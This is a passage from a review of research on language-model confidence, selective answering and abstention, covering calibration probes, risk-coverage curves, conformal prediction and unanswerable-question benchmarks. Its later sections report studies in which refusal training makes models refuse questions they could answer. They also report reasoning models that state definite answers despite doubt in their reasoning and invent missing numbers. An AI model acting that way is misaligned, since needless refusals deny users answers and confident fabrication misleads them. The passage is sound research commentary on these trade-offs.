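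Each model received two separate prompts, one only to answer the question and the other only to rate its confidence without solving the problem. For the first prompt, a linear probe learned to predict from the hidden state how often the model would be right in 50 attempts. For the second, another probe learned to predict the confidence rating. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

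Both probes worked in Qwen2.5, and the first one's output had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy. But the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result means that the model's confidence rating makes little use of the direction that best predicts its accuracy. Because two probes can have perpendicular directions and still pick up related information, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions, and they report the same separation.

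They then tested whether the confidence direction controls the model's stated confidence. They used 11 prompts that pushed the model towards high or low ratings, averaged the difference between the resulting hidden states, and added a multiple of this average while the model generated its rating. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average confidence was 64.7% without this change, 23.1% with a multiple of −0.75, and 99.0% with +0.75.

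This made it possible to correct the rating. The accuracy probe estimates the chance of success for each question, and the method then adds whatever multiple should bring the stated confidence to that value. On mathematics, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. The corrected rating adds no information to the probe's estimate, which a developer could simply display instead. The experiment is more useful as evidence that poor stated confidence need not come from a lack of information. As with earlier probes, though, that information may be mostly about how hard the question is.

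Miao and Ungar also compared the difference in average hidden states between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between these two differences reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving the problem disturbs the rating.

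The name is stronger than the experiment supports. The combined prompt asks for the rating first and the solution afterwards, and the researchers took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, when the model had been told to solve the problem but had not yet written anything. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training confidence before and after reasoning, explains why the order matters. A rating given before the solution, like P(IK), estimates how likely the model is to solve such a problem, while one given afterwards, like P(True), can take account of a mistake in that particular solution. Most of the prompts in the 2023 papers ask for confidence after the answer, and the reasoning models that now do best also state it then. Miao and Ungar's result doesn't show that those ratings are negatively related to accuracy, and their experiments leave open whether the separation persists in larger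 models.

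## When should a model decline to answer?

A confidence of 70% may be enough to answer a quiz question but not to name a dose of medicine. Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence signal exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chi-Keung Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading off errors against abstentions.

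### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

Let a right answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when $p$, the system's chance of being right, exceeds $t$, so the system should answer only then. With $t = 0.75$, a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

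The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. A model with 80% stated confidence but 60% accuracy would answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### Coverage and risk

Researchers usually evaluate a confidence signal at every threshold, not just one. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a threshold $\tau$ and $n$ questions, coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

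$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau] \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. If a system gives ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth are wrong, risk is 0 at 40% coverage, 20% at 50%, 14% at 70% and 40% when the system answers everything. A user who accepts an error rate of up to 20% can therefore let the system answer 70% of the questions. A smaller area under the curve means a lower average risk.

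The curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If a developer halved every confidence in the example, the threshold for each point would also halve, but the curve would stay the same. A developer with enough graded questions can therefore use the curve to choose a suitable threshold even if the confidences are badly calibrated. Without graded questions, the developer has to treat each confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, so calibration becomes essential.

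A target for average accuracy is also less strict than a confidence threshold of the same value. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 95% on half the questions and 65% on the other half, it can answer everything and be right 80% of the time. Under the penalty rule with $t = 0.8$, it should decline the second half, because each of those answers loses 0.75 points on average.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

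Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a system whose users ask both familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage, and then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia.

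The obvious confidence signal, the probability of the model's top answer, did poorly on the mixture because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single threshold treats these answers alike, so the system answered too many unfamiliar questions and too few familiar ones. When all the test questions came from one source, the top probability worked about as well as the researchers' own method. Calibration errors that differ between groups of questions can thus damage the ranking of the whole mixture, even if the ranking within each group is good.

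Their remedy was a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It uses seven features: BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another of the five datasets, never the one used for testing. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of this second training dataset with a test dataset.

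| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, BERT also trained on the unfamiliar data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and unfamiliar data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

A calibrator trained only on SQuAD can't learn that a given probability is less reliable on other material. Training it on examples from a second dataset as well lets it learn this, and some of the benefit carries over to a third. The benefit carried over best between similar datasets, such as two that both use snippets of web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs.

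The unfamiliar data accounted for only 2.4 of the 7.8 points gained at 80% accuracy. The rest came from using several features instead of one. Removing passage length lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%, and removing all the probabilities lowered it to 24.6%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but length also differs between datasets, so the calibrator may partly have learned to recognise which dataset a question came from.

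Kamath and colleagues raised coverage further, to 60.0%, by adding features from Monte Carlo dropout, which required running BERT 30 times per question. For one pair of datasets, 62% of a sample of confident answers marked wrong were acceptable alternatives or slightly different phrases from the passage.

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared ways of deciding when BERT should decline to answer. They used 17 datasets for question answering, detecting duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found that none of the methods they tried, which were dropout, label smoothing and three kinds of calibrator, was consistently and considerably better than relying on the model's top probability.

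Most methods helped slightly on familiar data. Dropout, for example, improved the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 0.28 points on the sentence tasks. Gains were smaller on unfamiliar data. Every method did worse than using the top probability on questions written to trick the model. A calibrator that read the full text did worse nearly everywhere. The simpler calibrators could use the predicted label as a feature, so they did best on a dataset where BERT was right 94% of the time when it predicted one label but 76% when it predicted another.

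These results don't refute those of Kamath and colleagues, because Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and averaged results over unfamiliar datasets. They did not mix each unfamiliar dataset with familiar questions, the setting in which the top probability fails. They also did not test a 2021 method by Xin and colleagues. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Xin and colleagues compared confidence estimators on language tasks and changed the training to improve confidence estimates with little extra computation.

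### Detecting unfamiliar inputs to text generators

A model that writes summaries or translations can fail in strange ways on unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news articles. When they gave it articles from CNN, it often produced "All images are copyrighted".

The model's own probabilities were not a useful sign that the articles were unfamiliar. Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is high when the model assigns its output a low probability. When used to detect articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

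They therefore measured how far a text lies from the training data. They averaged the model's hidden states over a text to get one vector $z$. To the vectors from the training data they fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and to those from general web text another with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score compares the distances to the two:

$$D(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

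A positive score means the text looks more like the general web than like the training data. When computed from the model's outputs, the score detected the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with an AUROC of 0.96.

A model can still summarize an unfamiliar article well, so detecting that an article is unfamiliar is not enough reason to decline. Ren and colleagues ranked every summary by perplexity and by distance, then added the two ranks. They compared the results with human ratings of 400 summaries, 100 each of BBC articles, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement with the ratings and 0 means none.

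| Signal | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity helps to judge summaries of articles similar to the training data, and distance from that data helps when the sources differ from it. A score combining the two discarded Reddit stories and dialogues first and BBC articles last. Its correlation with summary quality was about 0.4, so the system would still show many poor summaries.

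In a similar test on translation, the distance score failed to flag legal texts as unfamiliar, perhaps because they shared many words with the training data. This mistake did little harm because the model translated legal texts comparatively well.

### Ambiguous questions

A system may also be unsure what the user means. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, give the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?" The answer is Appalachia if the user means *Fallout 76*, but a later game would have another setting. If $d$ is a possible reading of question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ is

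$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

A model can have high confidence in its answer to each reading of an ambiguous question and still have no clear basis for choosing between those answers. Cole and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM to write out one reading of such a question and then answer it. They sampled ten responses and used the number that matched the answer from greedy decoding as a measure of confidence. When the readings varied across samples, the answers tended to differ, which lowered the measured confidence.

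They first compared this signal with three others on mostly unambiguous questions. Variety is 1 minus the ratio of different answers to samples. Self-verification is a version of P(True).

| PaLM | Natural Questions: AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | TriviaQA: AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.843 | 44.2% | 0.826 | 87.6% |
| Samples matching the greedy answer | 0.830 | 45.4% | 0.844 | 88.1% |
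| Variety of the samples | 0.814 | 44.8% | 0.829 | 88.1% |
| Self-verification | 0.712 | 9.0% | 0.740 | 81.8% |

Answer probability and agreement were about equally useful here. Self-verification had an AUROC of 0.71 on Natural Questions, yet it let PaLM answer only 9% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A cautious system gives only its most confident answers, and AUROC may not reflect mistakes among them because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. The 80% target was easy to reach on TriviaQA, where PaLM was right 72.5% of the time without abstaining. Given that starting accuracy, even a perfect ranking could have covered only 90.6% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

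Cole and colleagues report that agreement had a larger advantage on ambiguous questions. But their signals barely distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. The best reached 58% accuracy on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous. One possible reason is that almost every question is ambiguous to some degree.

When a question is unclear, asking for clarification is more helpful than declining. *CLAM* (2022) has the model do this when it classifies a question as ambiguous, and answer directly otherwise. On pairs of clear and ambiguous trivia questions, this greatly improved accuracy on the ambiguous ones without affecting accuracy on the clear ones.

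### Using self-evaluation to abstain

Self-verification did badly with PaLM, but other prompts and models gave better results. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) turned free-text questions into multiple-choice ones. They sampled four answers from PaLM-2, labelled them with letters and had the model choose one. Because all four could be wrong, they added a "None of the above" option and treated a high probability for it as a reason to abstain. They also tried asking the model whether each answer was correct, one at a time, as P(True) does. In a hybrid method, the model chose an answer from the list, and the score was the probability it gave to that answer being correct minus the probability it gave to "None of the above".

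| PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 48.2% | 0.398 |
| Length-normalised probability | 52.8% | 0.501 |
| Choice from the list | 58.3% | 0.532 |
| Choice from the list, with "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 |
| Separate question about each answer | 59.1% | 0.738 |
| Hybrid, with "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 |

Accuracy varies because each method also chooses which of the four answers to give. More probable answers were more often false, as one would expect on questions about popular misconceptions. The hybrid had the best AUROC, but its accuracy averaged over all abstention rates (58.1%) was about the same as that of the simpler separate question (58.2%).

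"None of the above" worked badly as an option in Anthropic's multiple-choice tests, where models gave it too little probability. But when the option is used to decide which questions to decline, its probability only has to rank them. The ranking can still be useful if that probability is always too low, as long as it is higher when all the candidate answers are wrong.

The method did not work for GPT-3, where no score had an AUROC above 0.52. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, so the researchers could not test "None of the above" on that model.

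Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained self-evaluation instead of relying on a prompt. Their method, ASPIRE, leaves the language model unchanged and learns two soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words:

1. The first soft prompt learns to make the model answer the questions correctly.
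2. The model generates ten likely answers to each training question, and a program labels them right or wrong by comparing them with the reference.
3. The second soft prompt learns to predict those labels.

ASPIRE's final score is a weighted sum of the logarithm of the length-normalised answer probability (weight 0.75) and the logarithm of the predicted chance that the answer is correct (weight 0.25). On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, OPT with 2.7 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.803 using this score, compared with 0.746 using semantic entropy. ASPIRE also needs no repeated sampling once the soft prompts are trained.

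Most of the improvement in selective accuracy came from better answers. The original model, using its answer probability as confidence, had an average accuracy of 75.3% over all levels of coverage. Learning the first soft prompt raised this to 90.8%, and learned self-evaluation added only another 1.8 points. With 1,000 training examples instead of 50,000, AUROC fell to 0.670, below the 0.710 of semantic entropy on the original model.

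Chen and colleagues also report that their small model did better at selective prediction on TriviaQA than the 30-billion-parameter OPT, although the large model answered more questions correctly. But they measured the large model's confidence only with untrained self-evaluation, which separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Kuhn and colleagues had obtained an AUROC of 0.83 from the same large model with semantic entropy, so the comparison does not show that the small model is the better choice.

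The same caution applies to newer models trained to say "I don't know". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such training with a separate confidence threshold. It concludes that the apparent advantage of training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

Declining to answer can be very effective when a trained evaluator chooses when to do it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) used a reward model, trained to judge each step of a solution, to choose among solutions and decide which problems to skip. Skipping 30% of the problems reduced the error rate from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those answered. The skipped problems therefore accounted for about 12 of every 14 errors.

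A system that abstains loses some right answers. *Post-Abstention* (2023) describes a system whose accuracy rises from 70% to 85% when it answers only 71% of its questions. It would have correctly answered a third of the questions it declined. The paper proposes retrying declined questions with another method and answering those where the new confidence is high enough.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated. It returns a set of answers instead of one answer or none. For multiple-choice questions it works as follows:

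1. Take $n$ questions with known answers that the model did not train on. For each, compute the score $s_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the correct option.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
3. For a new question, return every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

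If nine questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the error rate is 20%, then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$. The eighth score is 0.70, so the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.05, the method returns the first two.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten questions (nine old and one new) is equally likely. This holds if all ten are random draws from the same source. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. In that case the score is at most 0.70, and the correct option is in the set.

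The 80% is an average over questions and over random choices of the nine calibration questions. (Statisticians also call this rate coverage, but it is not the share of questions a selective system answers.) It isn't guaranteed for just the questions where the set contains only one option. For example, a model might return a single option on half the questions and be right on 60% of them, and return all four options on the other half. Its sets would contain the correct option 80% of the time, but a system that answered only when the set had one option would be right on only 60% of the questions it answered.

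Distribution shift breaks conformal prediction's coverage guarantee because a new question's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If the new questions are harder, the correct option may reach the 0.30 probability needed for inclusion only half the time, and then only half the sets will contain it. If the model stays confident, the sets will still be small, so their size may not reveal the drop in coverage.

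Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied the method to LLaMA's answers to MMLU questions. They also examined the effect of calibrating on one subject and testing on another, where exchangeability may fail.

Free text has no fixed list of options, so Quach and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, sample answers one by one, discard low-quality ones and stop when the set of remaining answers seems sufficient. They use graded examples to choose the rules for discarding and stopping, so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. This guarantee again requires new questions to resemble the graded ones. If the model never samples an acceptable answer to a question, no stopping rule can produce a set that contains one.

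### Benchmarks that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstention. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the cost rule with $t = 0$, under which any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with some false statements.

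Grading that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right. The model that abstains scores 60 and the model that guesses scores 70. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the model that guesses scores −20.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold $t$ and the penalty in the instructions for each question. (Their paper gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) A single model can adapt to each stated threshold, whereas if the threshold is unstated, a cautious model may be best under one penalty and a bold one under another. Researchers could also check whether a model is right more than 90% of the time on the questions it answers at $t = 0.9$, without asking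 it for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in benchmarks that developers already use, because a few specialised tests of false statements could not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

The incentive follows directly from the arithmetic, but the paper does not show how much it contributes to the false statements of real models, because it does not compare models trained under different grading rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about benchmarks and also attributes the problem to RLHF, in which raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. If so, changing the benchmarks would leave part of the problem in place.

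Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the training reward, which made their model much less overconfident on familiar questions. This is only indirect evidence on whether changing a benchmark's grading would affect abstention, because they changed how the model was trained and measured its stated confidence. A model that is equally confident in all its answers can only answer everything or nothing, whatever the grading rule.

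## Can models recognise questions that have no known answer?

A system that declines whenever its confidence is low treats all doubtful questions alike, but the most useful reply depends on why the model can't answer:

- The model may lack a fact that other people know. A LLaMA model that was asked where Blaine Willenborg was born answered New York, when the right answer is Miami. It should have admitted that it didn't know.
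- The question may rest on a false or missing premise. If someone asks why mice can catch cats, the model should correct the assumption. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the model should ask for the dog's weight.
- Nobody may know the answer, for example to a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050. The model should explain that this is unknown, and perhaps discuss the possibilities.

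Whether a question can be answered depends on the model only when the obstacle is a fact the model hasn't learned. A better-informed model might give Willenborg's birthplace, but no model can calculate a dose without the dog's weight. Recognising a false premise or an unsolved problem requires knowledge of the world and careful reading, but not knowledge of the model's own limits.

### Questions that nobody can answer

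Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built the SelfAware dataset. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. Most of these concerned matters of taste, unsettled science, philosophy or the future. They added 2,337 answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

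A program compared short stretches of each reply with a list of sentences such as "The answer is unknown", and counted the reply as uncertain if any similarity exceeded 0.75. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unanswerable questions that received an uncertain reply) and precision (the share of uncertain replies that went to unanswerable questions). A model that expressed uncertainty about every question would score 47%.

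GPT-4 scored 75.5% and two volunteers averaged 84.9%. Both results come from samples of only 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Larger models generally did better, as did models trained to follow instructions. Adding instructions and solved examples to the prompt also helped.

GPT-4 correctly answered only 43% of SelfAware's answerable questions. Admitting ignorance on the rest would have lowered its F1, because SelfAware counts uncertainty about any answerable question as a mistake. The test therefore measures whether a model recognises questions that nobody can answer, not whether it recognises gaps in its own knowledge. Some of the labels are also debatable. One "unanswerable" problem asks how long 24 dollars would last someone who spends 3 or 5 dollars a week. A good reply could say eight weeks at the lower rate or nearly five at the higher, without expressing uncertainty.

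Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, made a larger dataset, KUQ, with 3,437 unknown questions written by paid crowd workers and 3,447 known ones. The workers explained why each unknown question had no definite answer. The categories of unknown questions include unsolved problems, false assumptions and ambiguous questions.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models to answer the known questions and express uncertainty about the unknown ones. The table shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of unknown questions a model misses equals the share of known questions it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 had a rate of 25.1% on KUQ without this training.

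| Equal error rate, before / after training on KUQ | KUQ | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 43.3% / 35.5% | 42.3% / 34.3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 48.9% / 28.4% | 52.9% / 26.3% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 30.9% / 27.5% | 31.9% / 27.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 45.1% / 25.2% | 41.9% / 23.2% |

Base models began to improve with about 256 training examples and chat models with about 512. Training slightly lowered accuracy on the known questions.

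### Invented animals and false premises

Researchers rarely know what a model's training text contained, so it is hard to find facts that the model can't have seen. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved this by writing questions about invented things, such as how long an animal called a "Leogoteo" lives in the wild. Their benchmark also has questions with false premises, and real search queries in which an invented word replaces a noun. Each part includes answerable questions for comparison.

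| Share of questions refused | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.1% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude 2 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 53.8% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama 2 base, 13 billion | 7.1% | 6.7% |

The base models rarely refused, and they refused almost as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so a refusal was little help in identifying unanswerable questions. Later training concentrated refusals more on unanswerable questions, but it also made the models refuse answerable ones more often.

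Liu and colleagues also compared the confidence that models stated when asked with the confidence that their ordinary replies conveyed. GPT-4 rated the confidence of the ordinary replies, and the researchers checked its ratings. The confidence a reply conveyed was a considerably worse guide to its accuracy than the stated confidence. Apart from outright refusals, models rarely hedged unless prompted to.

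### Training a model to admit ignorance

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model the correct answer to every training question, including questions it could not have answered. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches the model to guess. Their alternative has three steps:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference. It adds "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
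3. The model trains on these labelled answers.

The original method labels a lucky guess "I am sure", which is a problem on four-option questions. A variant has the model answer each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This variant was generally better than the original at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Another variant replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with a phrase such as "It is impossible to know", so the trained model either answers or refuses. This makes the drawback easy to calculate. The table gives rounded results per 100 questions for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, tested on ParaRel (a set of short factual questions) and MMLU.

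| Per 100 questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | Refusal training: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 / 57 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51 / 49 | 33 / 16 / 52 |

On familiar ParaRel topics, refusal training removed about 28 wrong answers and 28 right ones. Elsewhere it removed roughly two or three wrong answers for every right one. Not all the lost right answers were facts the model had known, because some would have been guesses and ordinary fine-tuning may also have taught it new facts. The loss is still large for a user who wants answers.

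Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured this cost directly by comparing each model's replies before and after training. Their prudence score covers questions that the model failed to answer correctly both times, and gives the share that the trained model refused. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model originally answered correctly but now refuses. The honesty score gives both equal weight:

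$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(S_{\text{prudence}} + 1 - S_{\text{over-conservativeness}}\bigr)$$

A model that never refuses scores 50%, and so does one that always refuses.

Yang and colleagues compared a plain prompt that allowed refusal with several kinds of training. They built the training set from 8,000 TriviaQA questions, each of which Llama 2 chat answered ten times. "Simple refusal" trained the model to refuse questions it never got right in ten attempts. "Confidence in words" did the same, but added a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain" to the other answers. "All ten samples" included every attempt, with each wrong answer replaced by a refusal. The second test set consisted of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, which was not used in training.

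| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters: prudence / over-conservativeness | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% / 12.5% | 19.8% / 5.0% |
| Simple refusal | 47.7% / 9.9% | 31.0% / 9.8% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% / 10.7% | 51.1% / 13.6% |
| All ten samples | 67.7% / 15.9% | 64.7% / 24.4% |

Training on all ten samples gave the best honesty score on both datasets, but that score gives prudence and needless refusals equal weight. The original model answered 74% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so refusing 15.9% of those loses about 12 right answers per 100 questions. A prudence of 67.7% on the other 26 avoids at most 18 mistakes. Expressing confidence in words loses about 8 right answers and avoids at most 15 mistakes, which is the better trade unless mistakes are very harmful.

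### Learning the limits of knowledge or the look of a question?

A model could learn to refuse unanswerable questions without learning anything about its own knowledge. Questions about the distant future or the nature of happiness have recognisable subjects and wording, and a model trained on labelled examples may learn to detect only those features. This is a small fault for questions that nobody can answer, because people also recognise them by their subject. It becomes serious if developers expect the same model to refuse questions about facts it hasn't learned, such as a person's birthplace.

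The success of KUQ training on SelfAware does little to answer this objection, because both datasets took their known questions from the same three sources and their unknown questions from elsewhere. Matching known and unknown questions by meaning removes some of the difference in subject, but a model may still be able to tell a quiz question from a reflective question on Quora.

R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty* are less exposed to this problem, because their labels depend on whether the model itself answered correctly, and every training question has an answer. After R-Tuning, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA expressed uncertainty on 96% to 98% of unanswerable questions from SelfAware and two other sets, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. However, they ran these tests only on unanswerable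 questions, so a model that expressed uncertainty about every question would score 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which Llama 2 could not have known, and 1,000 easy questions that Llama 2 had written and answered itself. The version that stated its confidence in words refused 79.9% of the first set and 3.6% of the second. The researchers take such results as evidence that the model had not just learned a shortcut from TriviaQA. But questions about recent papers look very different from easy general knowledge questions, so the model could have used a different shortcut.

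Their results on Natural Questions are more convincing, because the known and unknown questions come from the same source. The model trained on all ten samples refused 64.7% of the questions it could not answer and 24.4% of those it had answered correctly. Similarly, on new ParaRel topics, the original LLaMA had answered 34% of all questions correctly, but 69% of those that its refusal-trained version did not refuse.

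These refusals therefore correlate at least partly with which questions the model can answer. They may still reflect how difficult the questions are in general rather than the model's knowledge of its own abilities, and the same doubt applies to trained predictors such as P(IK).

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It groups the questions by the reason for abstaining: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It excludes SelfAware because that dataset's questions don't have these labels. The benchmark counts asking for clarification or correcting a premise as abstention. A language model judged each reply and was 88% accurate on a sample labelled by people.

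Models did well on questions with unknown answers but struggled with the other groups. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained ranged from nearly all on a small set of unknowable questions to almost none on MediQ, which used medical questions stripped of all information about the patient. Increasing Llama 3.1's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed its average. Yin and colleagues, who tested models on SelfAware, had found that size helped, but that dataset consists mostly of the kind of question that newer models already handle well.

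Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics, where the researchers made problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers. When one of them, s1.1, had a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

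Rewarding right answers may be one reason models fail to abstain. Tülu 3 is a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training. Training on example answers and preferences improved abstention for most groups of questions, but not for those with missing context. Reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers then made abstention worse.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more wrongful refusals. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on this. They can therefore fail to abstain even when they recognise that a problem is unsolvable.

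### Remedies in 2026

Later studies treat noticing a problem and declining to answer as separate skills. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures how often models identify the missing condition and, separately, how often they abstain in their final answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that changing the reward can improve abstention.

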